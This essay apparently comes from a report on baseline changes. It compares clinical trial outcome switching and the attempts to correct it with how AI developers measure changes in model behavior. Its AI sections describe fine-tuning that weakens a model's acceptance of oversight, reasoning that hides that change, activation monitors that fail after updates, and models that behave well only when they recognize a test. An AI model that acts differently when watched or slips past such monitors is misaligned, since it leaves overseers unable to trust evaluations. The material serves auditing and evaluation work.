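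The developers' good intentions did little to reduce the harm. OpenAI wanted a more helpful model, and Anthropic wanted shorter answers. Both had sensible reasons and some favorable test results, so an auditor who asked only for those would have approved the changes. Users' complaints later revealed much of what the tests had missed, although users could not tell whether the problem was in the model, the prompt or the servers.

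Retaining the old version made the repairs possible. OpenAI could restore the previous GPT-4o within about a day because it had kept that version, and Anthropic could measure one line's effect on Opus 4.6 because that model was still running. Le Noury and colleagues could revisit a trial 14 years after its publication because GSK still had the patients' records.

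## Tests of remedies in clinical research

People outside the trial discovered the ACTT-1 change by comparing two versions of its registry entry. Most trials are never checked this way. Since registries became common, reformers have tried to make registration effective by requiring it, writing to journals about discrepancies, showing registry entries to peer reviewers and threatening sponsors with fines. Few researchers have measured whether these efforts changed behavior. Only one of the 89 audits reviewed in *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* included an attempt to correct the discrepancies.

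### Requiring registration

The most encouraging evidence concerns registration itself. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). None of the teams that published before 2000 had registered their trial before publication, while all of the later teams had. The treatment significantly improved the primary outcome in 17 of the 30 earlier trials (57%) but only 2 of the 25 later ones (8%).

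One explanation is that the earlier teams could measure many outcomes and report whichever turned out best. The later trials offer some support for this, since in 12 of the 25 the treatment had a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If those teams had been free to choose their main measure after seeing the results, about half of the later trials might have looked successful too, close to the earlier rate.

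Kaplan and Irvin say their study cannot show that registration caused the drop. Registration and publication date coincide perfectly in their sample, so anything else that changed around 2000 could be responsible. They found little support for two alternatives. The share of trials that used a placebo barely changed (60% before, 64% after), so tougher comparators don't explain the result. Industry support was very common in the later trials and would, if anything, have pushed them toward favorable findings. Other possibilities are harder to dismiss. Ordinary care for heart disease had improved, leaving new treatments less room to help. NHLBI was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones.

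The outcomes measured also changed. About half of the earlier trials measured intermediate signs such as blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, which are easier to improve than survival, but only four of the later trials did. A rough sorting of the trials in Kaplan and Irvin's tables suggests that this change does not fully explain the drop in positive results. Among trials that measured deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, 7 of 14 earlier trials showed a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones.

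A more serious difficulty is that Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its entry predated publication. Of the 25 later trials, 18 had started before 2000, when the registry opened, so those teams declared their outcomes while the trial was already running. The declaration still limited what they could claim at the end, but it does not prove that they had seen no results. The study makes it plausible that a public commitment restrains researchers, at least when the funder is closely involved, but it does not separate the effect of registration from that of the funder.

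### COMPare: 58 letters to five journals

In the COMPare project, Goldacre and colleagues tested whether registration was enough to make articles in leading medical journals match their registered plans, and whether the journals would correct articles that did not match. They checked every trial that five leading journals published between October 19 and November 30, 2015, and wrote to the journal about each one with a discrepancy while the article was still new. All five journals were publicly listed as endorsing the CONSORT reporting standard.

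For each of the 67 trials, a researcher first looked for a protocol dated before the trial began, or a later version whose change log showed the original outcomes. If neither was available, the researcher used the last registry entry dated before the trial began. The researcher then searched the article and its appendices for every planned outcome, noted whether each had kept its primary or secondary status, and listed any new outcome that the article did not identify as new. A second researcher checked the work, and a senior academic repeated the extraction. Assessing each trial took between one and seven hours.

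The articles correctly reported 76% of the 97 planned primary outcomes and 55% of the 818 secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes without saying they were new, more than five per trial, and declared only about one new outcome in seven. Fifty-eight trials (87%) had at least one discrepancy. That figure is so high because a single missing or added secondary outcome counted as a discrepancy. Thirteen trials (19%) left out a primary outcome.

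Goldacre and colleagues sent 58 letters based on a standard template. Each letter described the discrepancies and the breach of CONSORT, and did not speculate about motives or possible harm to patients. The journals published 23 of them (40%).

| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5, online (some also in print) | None |
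| *The BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2, online | None |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 | – |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16, in print | 150 days |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*) | 22 | 20 | 0 | – |
| All five | 67 | 58 | 23 | 104 days |

Letters about articles took a median of 99 days to appear, and the median would have been longer without the seven that appeared online immediately. *The Lancet* gave readers two weeks to send a letter, then took up to 257 days to print it. Most readers of a new trial had probably read it by then.

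Journals also published letters without correcting the articles. Only one of the 58 letters led a journal to correct how an article had reported its outcomes. *The BMJ* issued that 149-word correction to a trial of computerized therapy, but did not correct another trial with similar problems. *Annals* corrected one article's statement about data sharing. The authors had promised to supply their protocol on request, but the drug company Gilead then told the COMPare team that the protocol was confidential.

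A journal's willingness to print criticism was a poor guide to the quality of its articles. *NEJM*, which rejected every letter, had correctly reported 27 of 28 planned primary outcomes, the best record of the five journals, while *Annals*, which published every letter, had correctly reported 4 of 9. The numbers are small, but they suggest that accurate reporting and openness to correction need separate checks. An AI developer that writes careful system cards might still have no process for handling errors that outsiders find.

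### The objections of editors and trialists

The editors of *Annals* made the broadest objection. They had learned from experience that planned outcomes can turn out to be poorly chosen or wrong, and they wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". They were right that planned outcomes sometimes need to change. The committee behind CONSORT's own example of good practice changed its primary outcome for sound reasons. But COMPare counted any openly declared change as correct reporting, so the objection does not apply to it. An editor who thought a new outcome was better could have kept it and added a sentence saying it was new.

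*Annals* also argued that the discrepancies it had reviewed would not alter anyone's interpretation of the trials. This objection has more merit, because Goldacre and colleagues did not judge which discrepancies mattered, and many of the missing secondary outcomes may not have. They replied that CONSORT makes no exception for harmless changes, and that tolerating undeclared changes in general makes room for misleading ones. A stronger reply is that readers cannot judge the importance of a change they don't know about, and the people who called these changes unimportant had approved the articles.

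Several editors dismissed the registries as outdated or vague. *Annals* preferred to rely on protocols, but none of its five trials had a publicly available protocol from before the trial began, so outsiders could not repeat its check. *JAMA* considered errors in a registry entry mainly a matter for the people who run the registry. *NEJM* replied that any interested reader could compare the article with the registry and the protocol, a comparison that had taken the COMPare team up to seven hours per trial. *NEJM* and *JAMA* also blamed a lack of space for missing outcomes, although their articles reported many unplanned ones. *NEJM* wrote that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply" with CONSORT.

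Some disputes were about facts. *NEJM* gave journalists a document listing six supposed errors in COMPare's assessment of one hepatitis C trial. In one, the editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended. The planned outcome was the later measurement, which shows whether the virus stays away once patients stop taking the drug, and the article did not report it. Goldacre and colleagues concluded that the journal was wrong on all six points. They were judging their own dispute, but they had published their coding sheets, so readers can check their conclusion. Across the project, they acknowledged two mistakes among 756 discrepancies.

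In a companion study, Goldacre and colleagues analyzed the replies from the researchers who had run the trials. Twenty teams answered the 23 published letters, and by the COMPare team's account nearly all of the answers contained inaccurate or problematic statements. A common mistake was about timing. The team behind PATHWAY-2, a trial of treatments for high blood pressure, said it had listed all its reported outcomes in the registry before unblinding. If so, the team could not have chosen them for their results, an important defense against a charge of bias. But under CONSORT, researchers should declare any change made after the trial starts, and readers of an article that does not mention the change have no reason to look up when it happened. The defense was also hard to check, because the registry had listed different outcomes in February and July 2015, and neither list matched the protocol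 from June.

Another team's article reported symptoms of depression and anxiety at several points over two years. COMPare counted each measure at each time point as a separate outcome, which produced 21 undeclared outcomes, and the trialists thought this exaggerated the problem. Their objection to the total was reasonable, since the 21 results are closely related. But if a treatment's effect varies over time, a team could report only the time points that give the result it wants, and counting them separately guards against this.

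Other trialists said that the planned outcomes would appear in later publications, that their motives were honest, or that running a trial is extremely hard work. One team wrote that its article had announced a later paper on the missing outcomes. Goldacre and colleagues found no such announcement and asked the team where it was. The journal did not publish their question, and they received no reply.

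COMPare covered six weeks at five elite journals, and editors may have treated an organized campaign differently from single letters. It also had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the letters improved later articles. In April 2016 *Annals* began requiring authors to submit protocols for publication with their trials, but the journal told reporters it had planned this before COMPare complained. The project did establish that careful, specific and mostly undisputed evidence of a discrepancy very rarely led to a correction.

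The COMPare team also followed the rule it was enforcing. At the end of the project, it added two outcomes that were not in its protocol and identified both as additions in its article.

### Checking the registry before publication

A discrepancy would be easier to correct if someone found it while the article was still under revision. Peer reviewers, the outside experts who comment on a manuscript before publication, could check it against the registry. *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process* surveyed 676 people who had recently reviewed a trial and found that only about a third had examined its registry entry. The main reason the others gave was inconvenience. Of the reviewers who found a discrepancy, 89% mentioned it in their review. An obvious remedy was to give every reviewer the registry information.

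Jones, Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End Points of Randomized Trials*, tested this remedy at 13 medical journals. Their study, known as PRE-REPORT, used a stepped-wedge design, in which all the journals began with their usual peer review and switched to the new procedure one at a time, in random order. This allows researchers to compare manuscripts before and after the switch without mistaking a general trend for an effect of the procedure. After a journal switched, its reviewers received a data sheet showing whether the trial was registered, when registration and enrollment had begun, and what the registered primary outcome was at that point. The handling editors could see it too. Nobody told the reviewers they were part of a study.

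The study included 419 manuscripts, and the journals published 173 of them. Jones and colleagues asked two assessors, who did not know which manuscripts had come with a data sheet, to compare the published primary outcomes with the registered ones. An article passed if its primary outcome agreed with one that the trial's researchers had clearly defined and registered before enrollment.

| | Usual review | Review with data sheet |
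|---|---|---|
| Manuscripts submitted | 243 | 176 |
| Manuscripts published | 105 (43%) | 68 (39%) |
| Published articles that passed | 40 (38%) | 27 (40%) |

The raw pass rates were almost identical. After accounting for the study's design, the statistical model estimated that the data sheet lowered the pass rate by six percentage points (90% confidence interval −27 to +15). The study found no benefit, but it was too small to rule out a useful one.

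The measure of success also made improvement difficult. Of the 173 published articles, 106 failed, and 56 of those described trials that the researchers had registered late or not at all. Reviewers could not have made these 56 pass, because nobody can register a finished trial in advance. The only remedy at that stage is rejection, and the journals did publish a smaller share of unregistered trials (21%) than of trials registered in advance (47%). Of the 117 articles on trials registered in advance, 67 passed. The other 50 had a primary outcome that was different or too vague to compare, and a reviewer with a data sheet might have helped with those.

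Another weakness of the remedy was that reviewers and editors could ignore the information they received. In *Discrepancy review*, the TARG Meta-Research Group and Collaborators (2022) tried assigning an additional reviewer to compare the manuscript with its registration and write a numbered list of recommendations. The aim was to have authors remove or disclose each discrepancy, not to block publication.

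This feasibility study tested whether a proper trial would be possible. The group invited 18 journals. Five agreed to take part, but only two sent manuscripts, 21 in all. The reviewers began with a checklist of 18 items, such as hypotheses, outcomes, sample size and missing data. They found it slow and unreliable because the registrations were too vague for such detailed judgments, so they replaced it with eight guiding questions. For clinical trials, the median review time fell from 105 minutes to 28, although the reviewers had also gained experience by then.

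The 12 manuscripts that journals published had received 59 recommendations. Authors followed 31 fully and 10 partly, and did not follow 17. The remaining one turned out to be unnecessary. Most authors cooperated, and 13 of the 17 recommendations not followed were for just three manuscripts. The few editors and authors who answered a questionnaire all said they would use the procedure again.

These results are promising but weak. There was no control group, so some authors might have made the same changes anyway. One member of the team was editor-in-chief of the journal that supplied 18 of the 21 manuscripts, and few other journals would be as receptive. Only two of the published articles were main reports of clinical trials. Neither had a discrepancy in its primary outcome, but both had an undisclosed discrepancy in a secondary outcome. Pairs of reviewers largely agreed about which substantial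 discrepancies existed, but they agreed no better than chance on how important it was to address them (a kappa of 0.05 for submitted manuscripts). After discussion, they usually chose the more serious rating because one had noticed something the other had missed.

That last result gives AI developers a practical reason to have two people examine each proposed baseline reset. It also shows that using a scale from minor to major to decide which resets to disclose is risky, since reasonable people will apply the scale differently.

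### Changes that reviewers request

A reviewer can also introduce an undeclared change. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* (Hopewell, Witt and colleagues, 2018) surveyed authors whose trials had recently appeared in 18 prominent journals. Of the 893 invited, 258 (29%) responded.

Only eight authors said that an editor or reviewer had asked them to change or clarify the primary outcome. Hopewell and colleagues read their explanations and found that just two of these requests were for a real change. In one, a reviewer wanted the average severity of depression during the trial to be replaced with its severity at the end. The authors successfully resisted both requests.

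Requests for new analyses were much more common. Ninety-four authors (36%) received one, and 83 of them complied, most often to avoid rejection. Of the 94, 72 said their published article did not identify the additional analyses as unplanned. Even if those 72 included all 11 authors who refused, at least 61 articles contained an additional analysis that they did not identify as unplanned. A later audit would find these analyses and might suspect the researchers, even though the journal had requested them.

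Editors or reviewers also asked 60 authors to modify their conclusions, in 53 cases to make them more cautious, and 54 of the 60 did so. The survey probably makes peer review look better than it is, since everyone who answered had just had a paper accepted. Even so, it suggests that journals seldom cause authors to replace a primary outcome. Journals have more influence on the analysis, which registries record poorly. When an outside evaluator or a regulator asks an AI developer for an additional test, the baseline entry should record who asked for it and when, just as it would for a change the developer wanted.

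### Enforcing the duty to report results

The checks on articles had no legal force, but a 2007 US law requires the sponsors of certain trials to report their results in the public registry. The requirement took practical effect for trials due to report after January 2018. The FDA can notify a sponsor that its results are missing. If the sponsor does not supply them within 30 days, the agency can seek a fine of up to $10,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation.

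The FDA does not publicly track compliance, so there is no official compliance rate, according to *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* by the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at the University of Oxford. The institute therefore runs an independent tracker, which lists trials with overdue results, names and ranks their sponsors, and compares the fines the government could have imposed with those it has claimed. The institute was still updating the tracker in November 2026.

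In October 2026, the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex, for failing to report trial results (Russo 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). The letters show that the agency sometimes enforces the reporting requirement, but not how many other sponsors are late or how likely the FDA is to contact a late sponsor. Without those figures, a company cannot tell whether ignoring the deadline is a serious risk.

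Compliance looks better for studies that the FDA requests individually. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* describes research on studies that companies were required to do, or had agreed to do, when the FDA approved their drugs. Companies completed these studies for nearly nine in ten drugs and published the great majority of the results in the registry or elsewhere. The record may be good because the FDA knows exactly which study to expect from each company, and the company will need to deal with the FDA again. But these companies are hardly typical of everyone who runs a trial.

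The 2007 law is comparatively easy to enforce because a computer can calculate from registry dates how late a sponsor is. Checking whether the reported outcome is the one the researchers planned is harder to automate. A sponsor can meet the deadline and still have rewritten its primary outcome, as many had in the audit of sleep disorder trials, all of which had posted results. Similarly, a rule requiring AI developers to publish a baseline by a certain date would ensure that one existed, but somebody would still have to compare it with the previous baseline.

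### From finding a discrepancy to correcting it

That comparison needs to be assigned to someone. Most peer reviewers did not look at the registries, even though they were open to everyone, and PRE-REPORT found no improvement when journals gave reviewers the relevant facts without asking them to do anything. The TARG group got a better response by assigning a reviewer who made specific requests. The TARG study had no control group, so the difference is suggestive at best, but the task takes only half an hour per review, which is little time for a journal and would be for an AI company.

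The TARG group points out that a reader who discovers a discrepancy has no clear way to report it. The COMPare team could send letters to the journals, but the editors who controlled the letters page had approved the articles under criticism, which Goldacre and colleagues see as a conflict of interest. They suggest that journals should publish online every letter that meets a basic standard of quality. They also think an external appeals process would probably be valuable, but warn that it could be cumbersome and that interest groups might abuse it. They know of no evidence on whether such oversight works.

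Where a correction appears also matters. Anyone could read the abstracts of the *Annals* trials, but only registered users could read the comments pointing out what was wrong with them.

An outsider who finds an undeclared reset in an AI company's system card is in a weaker position than the COMPare team, since system cards have no letters page and the company alone decides whether to revise them. Auditors need a guaranteed way to seek corrections, whatever legal powers they may eventually have. The company should have to answer each objection by a fixed date and publish the objection and its answer beside the disputed baseline. Someone who did not approve the reset should decide whether the entry needs correcting.

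## Controlled experiments on measuring a change in model behavior

Before correcting a baseline, researchers have to show that the model's behavior changed. In the cases from AI companies, nobody knew the true size of the change, so they couldn't tell how much the tests had missed. Researchers can avoid this problem by causing a change of known strength and checking whether their measurements detect it. Jerry Kaplan's experiments with harmful medical advice are a detailed example.

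### A change of known strength

Kaplan used two small open models. Qwen3.5-9B can reason step by step before it answers, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has no reasoning phase. He fine-tuned both (trained the finished models further) on 6,000 medical questions with answers. He varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful rather than correct, which he calls the dose, from 0% to 100%. He kept the questions and the amount of training the same, so copies of a model differed only in dose.

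Kaplan measured the effect with three sets of probes. The first, which he calls self-interest, used 30 questions to test whether a model would turn down resources or access that its task did not require. The second used 30 questions to test whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each question in these two sets had six wordings, making 180 probes per set. The third set was 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. An AI classifier labeled each reply as aligned or not, and Kaplan compared the model versions probe by probe.

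In most comparisons, Kaplan's reference model is the copy trained only on correct advice, because any fine-tuning can change a model. After training only on correct medical advice, Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points, and Qwen's fell by 31 points with its reasoning switched off. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons and treats them as exploratory, but they suggest that resetting the reference model can hide a drop in refusals after training on good data too.

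### Checking that no change reads as zero

Kaplan ran a null test by comparing each model's two sets of answers. The sets differ only by chance, so the difference should average zero. On self-interest, they typically differed by about three points. Across 40 combinations of model and settings, the 95% confidence interval excluded zero twice, as expected by chance.

An inaccurate scorer can still pass this test. Kaplan explains why in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), the earlier study that introduced the method. The scorer grades both samples in the same way, so the expected difference is zero however biased the scorer is. Even a scorer that called every reply aligned would pass. The test therefore has to be paired with a change the scorer should detect, and the harmful fine-tunes provide one. With reasoning on, Qwen's self-interest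 score was 12 points lower after training on entirely harmful advice than after training on correct advice (95% confidence interval 8 to 17).

The earlier study also included a check on the software. One condition used a faster text-generation method that provably leaves the distribution of a model's answers unchanged, apart from rounding, so any measured difference had to come from a fault in the experiment. Kaplan found two bugs this way that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality. A similar check might help developers catch faults like the ones that affected Claude's servers in 2025.

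Kaplan's readings for the unmodified Qwen varied by up to about three points from one rented server to another. Comparing two samples from the same server would not reveal this variation. An auditor who reuses a stored baseline could mistake a difference of that size for a change in the model, so it is safer to run the old and new versions side by side.

### How small a change the probes can detect

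The smallest change Kaplan's test can detect is 2.8 times the standard error (the typical chance error in the measured difference), at the power and false-alarm rate used earlier for sample sizes. This minimum depends on the model as well as the probes, as these figures in percentage points show.

| Comparison | Self-interest | Accepting oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on, 75% against 0% harmful | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
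| Qwen, reasoning off, 25% against 0% harmful | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama, correct advice against unmodified | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

The self-interest figure is lowest for Qwen with reasoning on because its score there is about 95%, and scores near 100% vary less.

When Kaplan found no significant change, he calculated how large a change would still be consistent with the data. With reasoning on, the copy of Qwen trained on 75% harmful advice scored 1.2 points below the reference on self-interest, and the 90% confidence interval for the difference stayed within 2.9 points of zero. With reasoning off, the copy trained on 25% harmful advice scored 4.7 points lower, which was also not significant, but the interval extended to a loss of 9.2 points. There probably was a real change, since the same copy gave harmful answers to 8% of a separate set of medical questions and the reference gave none.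 A developer could accurately report "no significant change" in both cases, but only the first result would pass a non-inferiority test with a five-point margin.

Rare behaviors are much harder to measure. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model, and replies to the same few questions are not independent.

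### Error bars that are too narrow

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, showed how much related questions can distort a result. If questions come in clusters, such as several about one passage, the ordinary standard error needs an extra term for each pair within a cluster:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2 = SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i \neq j}(s_{i,c} - \bar{s})(s_{j,c} - \bar{s})$$

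Here *n* is the number of questions, *s* with subscripts *i* and *c* is the score on question *i* in cluster *c*, and *s̄* is the average score. The added term is large when a model tends to get related questions right or wrong together. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. Kaplan avoids understating the error by treating each question and its rewordings as one unit. In his data, the correlation between rewordings multiplied the variance by up to three, so 180 probes could provide as little information as 60 unrelated ones.

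Researchers can reduce noise by comparing models question by question and by averaging many answers to each question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes noise due to the choice of test questions from noise in a model's answers to them. On a programming test with 164 questions, two models scoring around 50% have to differ by 11 points for the gap to be significant if a researcher compares only their averages. Comparing them question by question lowers this to eight points, and also averaging many answers to each question lowers it to between two and four. Miller advises against reducing noise by setting the model to answer less randomly, because this changes the behavior being measured.

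The scorer accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in Kaplan's results, and it gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it regraded 600 replies. He concludes that adding questions improves precision more than a better scorer would. But the 98.5% figure measures only one scorer's consistency with itself. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) argues that error bars should also reflect the choice of scorer and the wording of its instructions, since another reasonable choice could have produced a different result. Error bars that omit this uncertainty become more misleading as the data grow, because more answers shrink the random error but not the effect of those choices. The omission matters less for Kaplan's comparisons, where the same scorer grades both versions, than for a score published on its own.

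### A change hidden in the average

In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score diluted the large fall in self-interest because it weighted seven behaviors equally, so a change in one moved the average by only a seventh as much.

When an auditor picks out the worst category after seeing the results, its drop is often partly due to chance. Kaplan therefore wrote new questions for the two behaviors that had moved most and tested them again. The fall in self-interest shrank from 18 points to 12 but was still clear. The fall in accepting oversight shrank from 16 points to about three with reasoning on and was no longer reliable. An auditor who finds a drop in one category should likewise confirm it on fresh probes before calling it a change in the model.

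Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, found the same dilution in a simulated stream of chatbot answers. Li lowered the quality of answers on only one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the mild version of this decline, even when an expensive AI scorer checked 30% of the answers. A monitor that tracked each topic separately did detect it, and it avoided many false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before raising an alarm.

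### A change hidden by reasoning

Kaplan got his most surprising result by asking the same copies of Qwen the same questions with reasoning on and off. The table shows the change in self-interest, in percentage points, relative to the copy trained on correct advice. He did not train Llama at 25% or 50%.

| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
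| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama, which cannot reason first | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed to resist the harmful training until 90% of the data was harmful. With reasoning off, its behavior worsened steadily as the share of harmful data rose. Its medical advice followed the same pattern. When all the training data was harmful, it gave harmful answers to 54% of new medical questions with reasoning off and 7% with reasoning on. The exact share of harmful data at which behavior changes with reasoning on is uncertain, because Kaplan trained only one copy of the model at each of 90%, 95% and 99%.

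A small amount of reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate experiment on the 75% copy, the self-interest loss was 21 points with no reasoning and five points after at most 256 tokens (roughly 200 words), even though Kaplan usually had to cut the reasoning off before it was finished. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots also seemed to hide some of the loss, but that result is less certain.

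Kaplan checked whether the model was reasoning its way to a misaligned plan and then writing an aligned answer, and found this pattern in fewer than 2% of replies. He suggests instead that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly, and that reasoning gives its original safety training a chance to take effect. He has not tested these explanations directly.

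A test with reasoning on does not show how a model will behave in a product that runs with reasoning off, and companies often shorten or disable reasoning to save money. An auditor should test both settings and record how long the model was allowed to reason.

In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded replies that ran out of space and asked again. He later found signs that the longest reasoning contained more of the change, so discarding it may have made the model look better. Counting unfinished answers can reveal that a model has changed without the need for a scorer, but not whether the change is harmful. The unmodified Qwen almost never ran out of space, while the copy trained on correct advice did so at least once on 30% of the probes and the fully harmful copy on 40%.

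### When a scorer's bias cancels

AI scorers make mistakes, and the models they grade may be more capable than they are. Kaplan argues that this matters less for detecting change than for judging quality. Suppose the true aligned rates of two versions are *q*ₐ and *q*ᵦ, and the scorer adds the same bias *b* to both. Then

$$(q_B + b) - (q_A + b) = q_B - q_A$$

The scorer's bias cancels out only if the same scorer grades both versions. If a scorer with bias *b* grades the first version and a new scorer with bias *b′* grades the second, the measured change is wrong by *b′* − *b*.

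A constant bias cancels when two versions are compared, but some errors do not. Kaplan's classifier of medical advice flagged 77% of answers known to be harmful and none of the correct ones, so it would measure a true rise from 0% to 40% as a rise to about 31%. A bias can also depend on something that changed between the versions, such as the length of the answers in HealthBench. The null test can detect neither error, because both of its samples come from the same model.

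Kaplan's classifier labeled some replies in which the model had misunderstood the question and taken no position on its own behavior. Excluding these replies reduced the 30-point loss at 75% harmful to 28 points, and three borderline results were no longer significant. A second AI scorer, which graded replies from 1 to 7, detected nearly all the same changes. But it also missed the change hidden by reasoning, so scorers can agree and still miss a change if the model is tested under the wrong settings.

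### What happens when a scorer is replaced

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, changed only the scorer, asking older and newer versions of three open models to grade the same machine-learning research proposals. The newer Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Gemma was stricter on a specially constructed set of proposals, but the difference on a more ordinary set was small and uncertain. The newer Mistral gave the same score to 93% of the proposals, although it wrote a different explanation for each. It worked normally on code reviews, so a scorer that passes a check on one kind of material can fail on another.

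Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each problem. If the new scorer is uniformly stricter or more lenient, an auditor can adjust the scale. If it ranks replies in a different order, no adjustment to the old scores will reproduce the new ones, so the auditor has to grade the old replies again. If it gives almost everything the same score, the auditor should not use it for that test. They propose about 200 trial gradings to identify the problem.

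In a larger study, *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 AI models grade 2,377 student essays and compared five pairs of older and newer versions. In every pair, the two versions differed in how strictly they graded, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Mixing scores from both versions could therefore have shown a large rise or fall in the quality of students' writing that never happened. Regrading a fixed set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts, while the smallest needed about 100. The provider of one scorer withdrew it partway through the study. A developer who waits too long to compare an old scorer with its replacement may no longer be able to run the old one.

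Li's method deals with scorers that change without notice. People grade a fixed set of answers once, and the AI scorer regrades them at regular intervals. The monitored product cannot affect these answers, so only a change in the scorer can shift the AI grades relative to the human ones. Li switched the scorer to another version in 60 runs, and the method detected the switch every time and never attributed it to the product. When Li gave the scorer stricter instructions instead, the method attributed the change correctly in 110 of 120 runs.

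Li also tested the common industry practice of comparing recent scores with the human grades after every new observation and raising an alarm whenever the difference is significant at the 5% level. This raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. Li's own test, like alpha-spending, limits the total risk of a false alarm over repeated checks. But if the scorer and the product change at about the same time, the method by design attributes the change to the scorer, so a real decline in the product could go unnoticed until someone grades its answers with a trusted scorer.

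### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for a change there instead of in its answers. In the persona-vector method, they record the model's internal activity while it produces responses that show a trait, such as malice, and responses that do not. They subtract the average activity for the second group from the average for the first to get a direction associated with the trait, then measure how far training shifts the model's activity along that direction.

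*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) extended this to seven traits, including honesty, power-seeking and sycophancy. The researchers measured the traits on 115 neutral prompts during training and used earlier examples to identify which combinations of trait shifts went with harmful behavior. On training data not used to build the monitor, it missed 1.8% of the dangerous versions and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the safe ones. A monitor based on a single persona vector for evil missed 3.7% and raised false alarms on 25.5%.

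The false alarms happen because harmless training also changes a model's internal state. Nghiem and colleagues trained copies of four models on either dangerous or sensible answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In Llama, training on the sensible answers moved the internal readings 72% as far as training on the dangerous answers did, but almost none of the resulting behavior was misaligned. The monitor could still distinguish the two kinds of training by using the seven readings together.

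Kaplan applied their code to his own models. Qwen's power-seeking reading rose steadily with the share of harmful content in training, reaching 71% of its full shift at 75% harmful content, when the model's reasoned answers still looked normal. But training on correct advice had already moved the reading about twice as far as the harmful content then added. An internal reading can therefore reveal a change that doesn't appear in the model's answers, but showing that the change is bad requires a comparison with harmless training.

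### Internal monitors after an update

Such a monitor is useful across updates only if its readings keep the same meaning, and often they don't. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained detectors on the internal activity of two models, updated the models, and tested the unchanged detectors again. The measure of accuracy was AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of tests after various kinds of fine-tuning, but in only 2% after quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Detectors of private information failed most often. The loss also varies between models. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports losses of about 0.08 to 0.10 in a model with three billion parameters but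 at most 0.012 in one with seven billion.

A model update can make a detector of harmful prompts less reliable without changing its AUC. AUC depends only on the order of the detector's scores, so if an update raises every score equally, more harmless prompts cross the alarm threshold but AUC stays the same. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* reports 18 tests on publicly released updates. The false alarm rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in another, although AUC never moved by more than 0.006. In the worst case, false alarms rose from 1% of harmless prompts to 15%. When Mistral's 7B chat model went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the share of harmful prompts the detector caught fell from 74% to 37%. Most of the failures came from turning a raw model into a chat model, which is a bigger change than a routine update.

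Duan found a repair that takes few resources. It translates the updated model's internal activity back into the old model's terms. It worked in all 111 cases that needed it, though Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered half the lost AUC or brought AUC above 0.70. The same kind of repair did not reliably restore the false-alarm rate in the *Operating-Point Failure* tests. One version left the rate too far from its target in all 27 cases, and another did so in 13 of 27. Developers therefore need to check the false-alarm rate itself after every update.

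Nghiem and colleagues' monitor was also unreliable outside the conditions it was built for. When it was applied to a larger Qwen model without adjustment, one version missed every dangerous case, and recalibration reduced the misses to 16%. The monitor also failed to detect misalignment that was present before training began, and in that case recalibration did not make it reliable again. If a developer resets an internal monitor to a reference model that is already misaligned, recalibration may not reveal the problem.

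### Models that recognize tests

All behavioral comparisons assume that a model responds to a test prompt much as it would to a real request. Suppose a new version learns to recognize tests and refuses harmful requests only when it thinks it is being tested. It would score the same as the old version while behaving worse with real users. Adding questions or improving the scorer won't reveal the change, because the model's test answers are good.

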